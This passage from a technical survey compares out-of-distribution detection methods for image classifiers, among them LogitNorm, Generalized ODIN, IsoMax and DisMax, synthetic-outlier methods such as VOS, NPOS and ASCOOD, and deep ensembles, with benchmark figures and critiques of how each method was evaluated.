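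Training with LogitNorm lowered the MSP's average FPR95 on the same six datasets from 49.5% to 15.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% for CIFAR-100. Some of this gain is available without retraining, since the energy score reached 26.8% and 70.9% on the ordinary networks. The gain depends heavily on the OOD data. For the CIFAR-100 network, FPR95 fell from 79.1% to 46.0% on SVHN but only from 81.1% to 80.2% on the scenes of Places365. The six datasets contain textures, house numbers and scenery, so the results provide little evidence about unknown classes that resemble the known ones.

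Accuracy hardly changed, going from 95.0% to 95.1% for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, from 94.6% to 94.4% for a DenseNet, and from 75.2% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100. There may be a drawback that these figures don't measure. Wei and colleagues cite Kornblith and colleagues (2021), who found that logit normalisation and cosine softmax raised ImageNet accuracy but produced features that transferred less well to other tasks.

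The raw probabilities after LogitNorm training are also far too low to take literally. With ten classes and logits of length 1.48, the MSP can be at most 35%. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 67 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary network. Dividing the logits by a temperature fitted on held-out known images reduced these gaps to 0.4 and 0.7 points, respectively. Anyone who shows the percentages to users needs this step.

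### Cosine similarity and a learned scale

Cosine-based softmax removes length earlier, from the features and the class weight vectors. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) computes the logits as

$$z_c = s(x)\cos\theta_c, \qquad s(x) = e^{\mathrm{BN}(v\cdot h + b)}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the features $h$ and the weight vector of class $c$. The scale $s$ comes from a small extra layer with learned weights $v$ and offset $b$. BN stands for batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's outputs using their mean and spread over a batch of images.

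Training needs the scale $s$ because cosines cannot exceed 1. With ten evenly spread weight vectors, an image whose features point exactly at its class's weight vector has a cosine of 1 for that class and −1/9 for each of the others. Without a scale, its highest probability would be only 25%, and the loss could never get close to zero. In an ordinary last layer, long feature vectors can also produce high confidence despite a poor angle. Here only $s$ can do that, and the detector leaves it out at test time, using the highest cosine as the score.

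The "hyperparameter-free" in the title means that the method has no detection-specific settings to tune on OOD images. The method slightly reduces classification accuracy. To avoid this, the paper proposes classifying with a second, ordinary network, which roughly doubles the computation. The confidence then comes from a different network than the label, and the two networks may make different mistakes.

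*Generalized ODIN* gives a similar layer a probabilistic interpretation. An ordinary classifier's probabilities assume that the image is in-distribution. If $d$ stands for that assumption, then

$$p(y \mid d, x) = \frac{p(y, d \mid x)}{p(d \mid x)}$$

For an odd image, the probability that it is in-distribution might be 10%, and the probability that it is both in-distribution and a frog might be 9%. The classifier then reports 9/10, or 90%, for frog. To separate the two quantities, the paper builds each logit as a quotient, with a class term $u_c$ and a shared term $g$:

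$$z_c(x) = \frac{u_c(x)}{g(x)}, \qquad g(x) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{BN}(v\cdot h + b)\big)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps $g$ between 0 and 1. The class term can be the usual linear logit, the negative squared distance between the features and a learned class centre, or a cosine similarity. At test time, the score is either the highest $u_c$ or $g$, and low values suggest an unfamiliar image. Dividing by $g$ doesn't change the predicted class, because all the classes share $g$.

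Suppose a network uses the cosine and has ten classes:

| Image | Highest cosine | Other cosines | $g$ | Logits | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9 and 1 | 99.7% |
| Unknown | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9 and 1 | 99.7% |

The softmax probabilities are identical, but both the highest cosine and $g$ are twice as large for the known image.

Training can lower the loss on a correctly classified image by raising the class term or lowering $g$. On a typical image, a high class term is easy to reach, so there is less pressure to lower $g$. On an unusual image, the class term stays low and a smaller $g$ compensates. The paper describes this as only a tendency, because without OOD images there is no principled way to learn the two probabilities. On a misclassified image, training can push $g$ up instead, since a smaller $g$ would amplify the mistake.

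The main results use the cosine version with a small perturbation of the image, as in the original ODIN. For a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, AUROC rose from 78.1% with the MSP to 95.9% on SVHN, and from 76.4% to 98.6% on resized Tiny ImageNet images. The perturbation size is whichever of six candidate values most raises the average score of known validation images.

The layer also helps without the perturbation. In *Distinction Maximization Loss*, Macêdo, Zanchettin and Ludermir (2022) quote an AUROC of 91.8% on Tiny ImageNet for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.0% for their own ordinary network.

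Accuracy drops when there are many classes. The cosine version lowered a ResNet-34's accuracy from 95.2% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10, but from 78.5% to 75.8% on CIFAR-100. Dropout, which switches off a random 70% of the features at each training step, raised the CIFAR-100 accuracy to 77.2% but lowered the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 91.8% to 87.0%.

A further experiment in *Generalized ODIN* separates new classes from new styles. The network learned 173 classes of photographs from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in several styles. The table gives AUROCs for the cosine version with perturbation:

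| Test images | MSP | *Generalized ODIN* |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1% | 69.8% |
| Sketches of known classes | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| Sketches of new classes | 81.8% | 89.1% |

The method was much better than the MSP at recognising a change of style, but worse at recognising new classes in the same style. This is a reason to be cautious about the CIFAR results too, because many of them come from resized images, which a detector may recognise by the artefacts that resizing leaves.

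### Distances to class prototypes

In an ordinary last layer, an image's logit for a class keeps rising as its features move further along that class's weight vector, even far beyond any training image. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2019) prevents this with IsoMax, short for "isotropy maximization". IsoMax gives each class a prototype $m_c$, a learned point in feature space, and uses the negative distance from the image's features to that point as the logit. The logit is therefore zero at the prototype and falls in every direction away from it.

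With $d_c = \lVert h - m_c\rVert$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{-E\,d_y}}{\sum_c e^{-E\,d_c}}$$

The scale $E$ is 10 during training and 1 at test time. The score is the entropy of the resulting probabilities, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which is high when the probability is spread across many classes.

Suppose a training image is at distance 1 from its own prototype and 2 from each of nine others. With $E=10$, the true class has a probability of 99.96%, so the loss is nearly zero and further training would do little to widen the gap between the distances. With $E=1$, the same distances give a probability of only 23%, and the gap would have to be 10 to reach the same loss.

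Macêdo and colleagues justify this with the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the least committed probabilities consistent with what is known. The principle is a weak explanation for better detection, because detection depends on entropy being higher for unknown images than for known ones. A network that gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes for every image would have very high entropy, but its entropy would not separate unknown images from known ones.

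Removing the scale has the same effect on the probabilities as dividing the training logits by a temperature of 10. But in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a longer paper with the same main title, Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020) found that changing the temperature after training cannot replace training with the scale. They trained a network on SVHN with $E=1$ and then tried temperatures of 0.1 and 10. Both did worse than training with $E=10$ and then removing the scale, so the scale must also affect which features the network learns.

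The 2019 experiments show how much the loss and the score each contribute. These are AUROCs for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100:

| OOD dataset | Ordinary loss, MSP | Ordinary loss, entropy | IsoMax, MSP | IsoMax, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 71.3% | 72.7% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 74.7% | 76.3% | 89.2% | 92.0% |
| LSUN | 74.7% | 76.5% | 90.1% | 93.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the new loss, since entropy adds less than 2 points on the ordinary network and 1 to 3 points after IsoMax training. A better AUROC did not guarantee good performance at a strict threshold. When set to accept 95% of CIFAR-100 images, IsoMax with entropy still accepted 79.8% of SVHN images, compared with 84.1% for the ordinary network with the MSP.

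Macêdo and colleagues call their method "seamless", meaning that it loses no accuracy, doesn't slow predictions, and needs no extra data or tuning. By these standards, they criticise *Generalized ODIN* for its accuracy loss, its slow perturbation, and a search that used the same CIFAR images as the detection tests.

Their own results largely support the claim for IsoMax. Switching to IsoMax changed a ResNet-34's accuracy from 95.5% to 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.4% to 77.3% on CIFAR-100. They fixed $E$ at 10 after experiments on SVHN and found that higher values made little difference on other datasets. On a graphics processor, the CIFAR-10 ResNet took about 4 milliseconds for a prediction and score with either loss, while the perturbation used by other methods took 15 milliseconds. However, detection depended on how the code was written, improving when it calculated the probability and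 its logarithm in separate steps, although the combined calculation is mathematically the same.

A later version, IsoMax+, scales the features and prototypes to length one before measuring the distances and multiplies the result by a learned constant $s$ (*Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss*, 2021). The distance then depends only on the angle between them:

$$d_c = s\,\lVert \hat h - \hat m_c\rVert = s\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta_c}$$

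IsoMax+ is therefore closely related to the cosine methods. Its score is the distance to the nearest prototype. In 2022 experiments by Macêdo and colleagues, IsoMax+ lowered a ResNet-34's accuracy from 77.7% to 76.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 65.6% to 63.7% on Tiny ImageNet, although the IsoMax+ paper presents the method as seamless.

### DisMax and mixed training images

DisMax, short for "distinction maximization", is the method that Macêdo and colleagues developed from IsoMax+ in 2022. It adds the mean distance to all the prototypes, $\bar d$, to every class's distance, so the logits are

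$$z_c = -(d_c + \bar d)$$

Suppose one image has distances (1, 2, 2) and another has (2, 3, 3). Their softmax probabilities are identical, but the maximum logit is −2.67 for the nearer image and −4.67 for the other. Macêdo and colleagues found that known images are usually closer than unknown ones even to the prototypes of the wrong classes, so the mean distance carries useful information. Their score is

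$$S(x) = \max_c z_c + \frac{1}{K}\sum_c z_c - H(p) = -d_{\min} - 3\bar d - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy and a low value is suspicious. The simplified form on the right shows that the mean distance counts three times as much as the distance to the nearest prototype.

An optional second part changes the training images. Half of each batch consists of images assembled from patches of four others, and the network has to give a quarter of the probability to each patch's class. This resembles other ways of mixing training images that improve accuracy. The effect of mixing is clearest on Tiny ImageNet, where Macêdo and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 in four ways and tested it on ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult OOD dataset, and on CIFAR-10:

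| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, ImageNet-O | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 65.6% | 69.5% | 78.3% |
| IsoMax+ | 63.7% | 73.9% | 90.0% |
| DisMax | 64.2% | 79.0% | 96.9% |
| DisMax with mixed images | 68.0% | 72.8% | 83.1% |

Without mixing, DisMax detected unknown images much better than the ordinary network but was 1.4 points less accurate. With mixing, it was 2.4 points more accurate but lost most of the improvement in detection. The accuracy gain therefore seems to come from the mixed images, which an ordinary classifier could use as well.

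On the CIFAR datasets, the two parts worked better together. With mixing, a CIFAR-100 ResNet-34 was 80.6% accurate, compared with 77.7% for the ordinary one, and AUROC on Tiny ImageNet rose from 79.0% to 97.6%. But CIFAR-10 images, whose classes are closer to the known ones, remained almost as hard to detect. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images, the network accepted 78.0% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary network. Even for this small gain, Macêdo and colleagues had to use the MSP, which did better on these images than the combined score. They list the need for two scores as a limitation, since someone who deploys the classifier will not know which kind of unknown image to expect. On the larger images of Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, the combined score was always better.

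With DisMax, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet without mixed images fell only from 69.9% to 69.6%, and its AUROC on ImageNet-O rose from 52.4% to 75.8%. At the strict threshold, the DisMax network still accepted 80.9% of the ImageNet-O images, down from 98.8% for the ordinary network.

### What each method needs at test time

All these methods can give a prediction and a detection score in one forward pass. They differ in how closely the score is tied to the class probabilities:

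| Method | Detection score | Exceptions to one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence branch | The branch's output $c$ | Optional perturbation |
| LogitNorm | MSP | None |
| Scaled cosine | Highest cosine | A second network, if accuracy must not fall |
| *Generalized ODIN* | Highest class term, or $g$ | Perturbation in the main results |
| IsoMax | Entropy of the class probabilities | None |
| IsoMax+ | Distance to the nearest prototype | None |
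| DisMax | Distances and entropy combined, or MSP | None |

LogitNorm is the easiest to fit into an existing system, because software that already reads the highest class probability needs only a new threshold. IsoMax also uses only the class probabilities, but the software must calculate their entropy. The confidence branch has its own output, and the cosine methods, IsoMax+, and DisMax's combined score need values from before the softmax.

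The optional perturbations remove much of the speed advantage because they need three passes, as in ODIN. With the confidence branch, they lowered the WideResNet's FPR95 modestly, from 23.3% to 18.9%, and DeVries and Taylor chose the perturbation size using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset. Without perturbations, the confidence branch needed only one pass and no OOD images for tuning.

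## Can a network learn from outliers that it makes itself?

Methods that change the loss or the output layer, such as LogitNorm and IsoMax, train the network without outliers. Outlier exposure (OE) trains it on outlier images, but somebody has to collect and clean them. The training program can instead make synthetic outliers from known images or from noise, and the network learns to treat them as unknown. Some methods make whole images, while others make only feature vectors. Self-supervised tasks, whose labels come from the images themselves, also provide a training signal without collected outliers.

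Outliers that a network makes itself add no information about the unknown images that will arrive later. Every rule for making them is a guess about what those images or their features will be like.

### Sampling at the edge of each class

VOS, short for "virtual outlier synthesis", makes feature vectors because they have far fewer dimensions than images. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, start from the same model as the Mahalanobis distance, with one Gaussian cloud per class. During training, the program repeats these steps:

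1. Add the newest features to a queue for each class and drop the oldest.
2. Estimate the class means and the shared covariance from the queues.
3. Draw 10,000 random vectors from each class's Gaussian.
4. Keep the least probable vector of each class as an outlier.

The last layer turns an outlier $v$ into logits, which give it an energy $E(v)$. A small extra network $\phi$ then converts the energy into a probability that the input is known:

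$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E(x))}}$$

The full loss adds two terms to the classification loss, with a weight $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log s(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[-\log\left(1-s(v)\right)\right]\right)$$

If a known image gets $s=0.9$ and an outlier gets 0.3, the terms in brackets are 0.11 and 0.36. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, the added terms directly penalize high energy on known images. At test time, $s$ is the detection score.

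These outliers are not very far from the class mean. If a network's 512 features were exactly Gaussian, the least probable of 10,000 draws would have an unsquared Mahalanobis distance only about 12% larger than that of a typical draw. VOS therefore surrounds each class with a thin shell of outliers.

Du and colleagues tested VOS on CIFAR-10 and averaged FPR95, the miss rate on OOD images, over six OOD datasets. The average fell from 33.0% with the energy score to 24.9% with VOS for a WideResNet, and from 27.4% to 22.5% for a DenseNet. The WideResNet's accuracy fell from 94.84% to 94.68%.

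They also compared different kinds of outlier in object detection, where a network finds and labels the objects in a photograph. The network learned 20 classes, and the unknown objects came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7% |
| Mixtures of known objects' images | 61.2% to 64.0% |
| Features of known objects with added noise | 66.7% to 68.0% |
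| Images from a generative network | 83.7% |
| Random noise vectors | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Real photographs (OE) | 90.2% |

Outliers too close to the known data did more harm than good, presumably because the network learned to reject features that known objects also have. Random vectors, which require no modelling, gave almost half of VOS's gain over the plain energy score.

### Outliers without the Gaussian assumption

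VOS's weakness is that it assumes each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution. The six dog images from earlier, with features (−5, 0), (−4, 1), (−4, −1), (5, 0), (4, 1) and (4, −1), form two groups. The Gaussian fitted to them peaks at (0, 0), in the empty space between the groups, so VOS would almost never put an outlier there.

Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, replace the Gaussian model with nearest-neighbour distances. Their method, NPOS, works in three steps:

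1. For each training image, measure the distance from its features to their $k$-th nearest neighbour, and select the images with the largest distances as boundary points.
2. Around each boundary point, draw several candidates from a small round Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$.
3. Keep the candidate that is furthest from its own $k$-th nearest training image.

With $k=2$ and no scaling, the boundary points among the dogs are the four at (±4, ±1). Each is 2 away from its second-nearest neighbour, compared with 1.41 for the other two. Suppose the program draws the candidates (−4, 0) and (−3, 2) around (−4, 1). Their second-nearest dogs are 1 and 2.83 away, so it drops the first candidate, which lies inside the group, and keeps the second. NPOS can also place outliers on the sides of the groups that face each other.

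The added loss again separates known features from outliers, but $\phi$ now takes the features as input instead of the energy. NPOS also changes the classification loss so that each image's features point towards a prototype of its class. At test time, NPOS does not use $\phi$. The score is the highest softmax probability over the similarities to the prototypes, so the outliers affect it only by changing the features during training.

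Tao and colleagues mainly tested NPOS by fine-tuning CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions. The table gives average FPR95 on four OOD datasets for networks with 100 or 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| Method | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.9% | 67.3% |
| KNN | 17.9% | 42.2% |
| VOS | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| VOS with the NPOS classification loss | 15.1% | 41.3% |
| NPOS | 5.8% | 37.9% |

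The last two rows differ only in how they make outliers, so the comparison is fair. NPOS had a large advantage with 100 classes, but with 1,000 classes the average AUROCs were practically identical, at 91.2%, and NPOS had a higher FPR95 on both scene datasets. The classification loss also matters, since FPR95 with 100 classes rose from 5.8% to 17.9% when Tao and colleagues switched back to ordinary cross-entropy. Much of the performance also came from CLIP's pre-training. Before any fine-tuning, CLIP reached an FPR95 of 24.7% on 100 classes by comparing images with class names.

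Even without the Gaussian assumption, the generated outliers can fall inside the known data. The images with the most distant neighbours may be rare but valid members of their class, and a candidate near one can land among other known images. *OVOR* (2024), which uses virtual outliers in networks that learn new classes over time, notes that NPOS can produce outliers that lie within the training samples. Tao and colleagues found that detection got worse when $\sigma^2$ was too large, which they attribute to overlap with known data.

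### Mixing the features of two classes

An unknown animal may combine features of a dog and a horse. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, imitate this by taking features $h_i$ and $h_j$ from two images of different classes and mixing them:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda) h_j, \qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

They first train an ordinary classifier until it approaches neural collapse, a state in which the features of each class gather tightly around the class mean and the means spread evenly around a common centre. If every mean is at distance $m$ from the centre and there are $K$ classes, a mixture of two means is at distance

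$$m\sqrt{1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)\left(1+\frac{1}{K-1}\right)}$$

For an equal mixture with ten classes, this is 0.67$m$. Mixtures are therefore closer to the centre than known images, and BootOOD tries to reinforce that difference.

It does so with a separate "radius head", a small extra classifier that receives only the mixed features. During training, one loss trains the head to assign each mixture to one of several radii smaller than that of known images (four worked best on CIFAR-100), and another pulls the mixture towards its assigned radius. The main classifier never has to label a mixture, because mixtures are close to known images and training it to reject them could distort its class boundaries. A smaller term penalizes mixtures that point along any class's weight vector.

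The published algorithm does not quite match this explanation. It scales every mixture to length one before computing the losses, which removes the difference in length that the formula predicts. It also draws the target radius at random, so the head has no information to predict it from. Removing the radius losses lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 4.2% and accuracy by 1.3%, so they do have some effect, but it may not be the intended one.

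At test time, Wang and colleagues discard the head and apply a different post-hoc score to each dataset. These are their near-OOD results:

| ID dataset | Score | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Feature length | 92.4% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Entropy | 83.1% | 78.9% | 77.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | MSP | 84.2% | 86.6% | 86.4% |

On the CIFAR datasets, this is 0.9 and 1.5 points better than the best post-hoc score in their main comparison. But feature length, which the method is built around, had an AUROC of only 43.1% on CIFAR-100, worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues say they chose the scores using only known validation images. It is hard to see how, because testing which score best separates known images from unknown ones requires both kinds.

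Their comparison with other training methods deserves little weight. It lists the same NPOS results for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and it reports 59.6% accuracy for LogitNorm on CIFAR-10, where Wei and colleagues found about 95%.

### Rotation as a training task

Rotation prediction, a method from 2019, gives the network a second task. The program rotates each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and an extra output predicts the angle. Nobody has to label the rotations by hand, because the program chose them. To predict the angle correctly, the network has to learn how the parts of an object are arranged, which it might not need to tell the classes apart.

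At test time, the detector turns a new image $x$ all four ways. If $q_r$ is the probability that the extra output gives to the correct rotation of the turned image $x_r$, a common form of the score is

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \log p_c(x) + \frac{1}{4}\sum_r \log q_r(x_r)$$

A low value suggests that the image is an outlier. The left part is high when the class probabilities are far from equal, and the right part is high when the network recognises the rotations. If the network gives the correct rotation a probability of 90% each time, the right part is −0.11, and at 40% it is −0.92. Each image needs four passes through the network, one for each rotation.

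CSI, a method from 2020, rotates training images to make something closer to outliers. It builds on contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar features to two altered versions of one image and different features to other images. CSI also trains the network to give an image and its rotated copies different features, as if they showed different things, and trains an output to recognise the rotation. Without class labels, its basic score multiplies the length of an image's feature vector by its cosine similarity to that of the nearest training image. With labels, the network learns to predict combinations of class and rotation, and the score is the highest class probability after averaging over the rotations.

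Du and colleagues found CSI no better than the plain energy score on CIFAR-10. CSI's average FPR95 was 35.7%, against 33.0% for the energy score, with the WideResNet, and 47.8% against 27.4% with the DenseNet. CSI also loses accuracy on the OpenOOD benchmark.

Both methods depend on objects having a usual way up. A photograph of gravel looks equally natural at any rotation, so a classifier of surface materials would orient even images of known materials poorly. Unknown objects can also be too easy to orient if they stand upright in the same way as the known ones. A network that has learned the orientation of 90 types of aircraft can probably also predict the orientation of a new type.

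### Damaging the part that matters

Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, makes outliers by destroying the object in a known image while leaving its surroundings mostly intact. The method, ASCOOD, later appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2026). It uses the classifier itself to find the object. The gradient of the true class's logit,

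$$G = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x},$$

tends to be largest at the pixels that matter for that class. ASCOOD keeps only the largest values, typically the top 10%, sets the rest to zero and adds a large multiple of the result to the image:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, G_{\text{top}}$$

Adding a small step along the gradient makes the network more confident in the true class. Adding a very large one ruins the object but can leave the network confident, a mistake that training should correct. Subtracting the gradient also ruins the object, but it lowers the class's logit, so the network's confidence is already low and training has less to correct. In tests with unknown aircraft types, adding the gradient gave an AUROC of 89.8%, and subtracting it gave 83.6%. Another version of ASCOOD shuffles the selected pixels instead.

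ASCOOD's loss is the ordinary classification loss on known images plus a penalty for outlier predictions that are far from uniform, much as in OE. ASCOOD also standardises each feature vector by subtracting the mean of its $m$ entries and dividing by their standard deviation, then multiplies the result by a constant $\sigma$. This gives every vector the length $\sigma\sqrt{m-1}$, which limits the size of the logits.

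One of Regmi's tests, Waterbirds, is designed to expose reliance on backgrounds. It pastes water birds and land birds onto photographs, so that about 90% of the water birds appear over water. The OOD images are landscapes without a bird. An ordinary network's MSP had an AUROC of 77.2% on them, and ASCOOD reached 97.5%. Regmi also tested several methods on CIFAR and on aircraft and car models held out from training:

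| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | New aircraft types | New car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 91.6% | 80.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| VOS | 92.0% | 81.4% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| NPOS | 93.5% | 84.1% | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| Rotation prediction | 96.4% | 88.1% | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| ASCOOD | 98.3% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 91.9% |

By AUROC, VOS barely differs from the energy score on an ordinary network. Rotation prediction does very well on CIFAR but falls below energy on aircraft and cars, as expected if new types of aircraft and car appear the same way up as known ones. NPOS does worst there, perhaps because the edge of one aircraft type overlaps with the next.

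ASCOOD ranks first in every comparison, but it was also the method that could be adapted most to each dataset. According to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, the final outliers were randomly shuffled pixels for CIFAR-10, shuffled high-gradient pixels for CIFAR-100, added gradients for aircraft and cars, and images with Gaussian noise for CelebA, a dataset of faces. The post-hoc score also varied, and Regmi tuned the settings on OOD validation images, so real outliers helped to choose the method even though none were used in training.

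The CIFAR results also give little evidence about how well the network detects new objects, because all five OOD datasets contain digits, textures or scenes. The CIFAR-100 network did far better on handwritten digits (98.6%) than on the scenes of Places365 (81.9%). Finding the important pixels made little difference, since shuffling a random 20% of the pixels averaged 90.2%, only about a point less than shuffling those with high gradients. On CIFAR, the network may mostly be learning to detect disturbed fine detail.

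ASCOOD's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 76.6% on CIFAR-100, but rose from 87.9% to 89.6% on aircraft and from 92.7% to 94.2% on cars.

### Random noise before real images

Researchers at KAIST in South Korea use noise in a simpler way. In their method, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, the network trains briefly on random noise with random labels before it sees any real images. Random labels can't be predicted from the noise, so with ten classes the network learns to give each class about 10%. An untrained network can be much more confident than that, and the warm-up removes this overconfidence before ordinary training begins. The researchers report that the finished network is less confident on OOD images.

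The later training doesn't use the noise, so only the network's starting point keeps the confidence low. The method relies on real training raising confidence mainly on images like the training images. Confidence will also rise somewhat on images of new classes that share features with the known ones. The theorem by Hein and colleagues still applies to a finished ReLU network, however its training began.

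### Is this outlier exposure by another name?

For ASCOOD, very nearly. It trains the classifier to be unsure about a second stream of images, which is what OE does. VOS and NPOS differ more in form, because they train on feature vectors and learn to separate two groups. What all of them lack is new visual material. A collection of photographs contains fur, wheels and windows that the known classes may not have, whereas a damaged or mixed image is made from patterns the network has already seen. In place of that variety, each method relies on an assumption:

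| Method | Assumption about unknown images | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | Their features lie just outside the class Gaussians | They fall inside a class, or between its subgroups |
| NPOS | Their features lie beyond the sparse edge of the known data | The edge consists of rare but valid known images |
| BootOOD | Their features lie between known classes, near the centre | A new class closely resembles a single known one |
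| Rotation prediction, CSI | Their orientation is harder to recognise, or they resemble rotated known images | New objects stand upright like known ones, or known objects have no usual way up |
| ASCOOD | They show familiar surroundings without an intact known object | An intact new object shares the known object's main features |
| Noise warm-up | Real training raises confidence little on them | They share features with known classes |

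Feature overlap is a particular problem for VOS and NPOS. If the network maps a new kind of dog to the same place as a known one, training it to reject an outlier there would make it more likely to reject both. Because a sampled vector doesn't come from an image, it can't be used to train the earlier layers to distinguish the two. ASCOOD's outliers pass through the whole network, so training on them can change the features, but only in response to the kinds of damage ASCOOD does to images.

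Real photographs work better than synthetic outliers in some tests and worse in others. In Du and colleagues' object detection test, OE was 1.5 points ahead of VOS. On new aircraft types, however, OE with photographs of scenes reached an AUROC of only 82.9%, compared with 89.8% for ASCOOD. A damaged aircraft has more in common with an unfamiliar aircraft than a landscape does. On CIFAR-10, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* reports that OE with Tiny ImageNet photographs did better than ASCOOD on house numbers and Places365 scenes, but far worse on handwritten digits, with 86.4% against 99.7%.

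## What does an ensemble of networks add?

Each network starts from random weights and is trained on the images in a random order. Two networks trained on the same images therefore end up with different weights, and may respond differently to an unknown image. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017 to exploit this. Their method trains several networks separately and averages their softmax probabilities.

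Averaging the predictions of several networks, called the members of an ensemble, usually improves accuracy because the members make different mistakes. Disagreement between members also seems to offer a signal for OOD detection that a single network cannot give. All members learn the right answers on the training images, so they should agree on similar images. Training does little to constrain their predictions on unfamiliar images, so those predictions should differ more.

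### Measuring disagreement

The usual measure of disagreement is mutual information. For $M$ members with predictions $p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(M)}$ and mean prediction $\bar p$, it is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members:

$$\text{MI}(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

The left term is the total uncertainty of the ensemble, and the right term is how unsure the members are individually. Here are the values, in nats, for two members and two classes:

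| Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

Mutual information is high only when the members disagree confidently. In the third row it is zero because the members are unsure but assign the same probabilities. In the last row they choose different classes, but both are so unsure that the value is close to zero.

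Mutual information does not measure uncertainty that all members share, which can be an advantage. If a photograph of a known class is blurry, every member may split its probability between dog and cat in the same way. The score is then low, as it should be, because the image is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. But an unknown image also scores zero if every member makes the same uncertain prediction, just like an image that they all confidently assign to the same class.

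### Disagreement on ImageNet-scale images

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the evidence that disagreement between networks indicates an OOD input tends to come from low-dimensional toy data. They trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD datasets, including related ImageNet classes, plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, medical images and random noise. The table gives averages over the nine datasets and shows one dataset separately. Lower FPR95 is better, and the single-network figures are averages over the five members.

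| Networks | Score | AUROC | FPR95 | FPR95, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | MSP | 84.5% | 66.6% | 60.8% |
| One | Entropy | 86.0% | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| One | Energy | 88.6% | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| Five | Entropy of the mean prediction | 88.2% | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Five | Mean entropy | 88.1% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Five | Mutual information | 83.5% | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Five | Mean energy | 90.2% | 43.4% | 40.1% |

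On iNaturalist, disagreement among five networks was a far worse score for out-of-distribution detection than the entropy of a single network's prediction. The average of the five networks' entropies, which ignores disagreement, did about as well as the entropy of their average prediction, which includes it.

Xia and Bouganis explain this with the effect in the last row of the first table. Unknown images tend to make each member unsure, so the members seldom disagree with high confidence. When they compared known and unknown images with the same mean entropy, mutual information was about the same for both, though slightly higher for textures. The exception was ImageNet-O, whose makers chose images that a trained ResNet labels confidently. Mutual information was the best score on that dataset, presumably because the members made conflicting predictions with high confidence.

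To explain why ensembles detect better than single networks, Xia and Bouganis suggest treating each member as a detector in its own right. The members make mistakes on different images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes, just as averaging their class probabilities improves accuracy. Suppose two members give an unknown image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 of being OOD. Their logarithmic losses are 0.11 and 0.92, which average 0.51, while the averaged probability of 0.65 has a loss of 0.43. The loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the members' average loss, but this doesn't guarantee a better AUROC. If two members rank a pair of images correctly by a narrow margin and a third ranks it wrongly by a wide one, the averaged score ranks the pair wrongly. The benefit is therefore an empirical finding, though a fairly consistent one in these tests.

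If this explanation is right, averaging a better score should also help, and mean energy had the best overall results. But the choice of score mattered more than the number of networks. The energy of one network had a lower average FPR95 than any ensemble score based on softmax probabilities, with a fifth of the computation.

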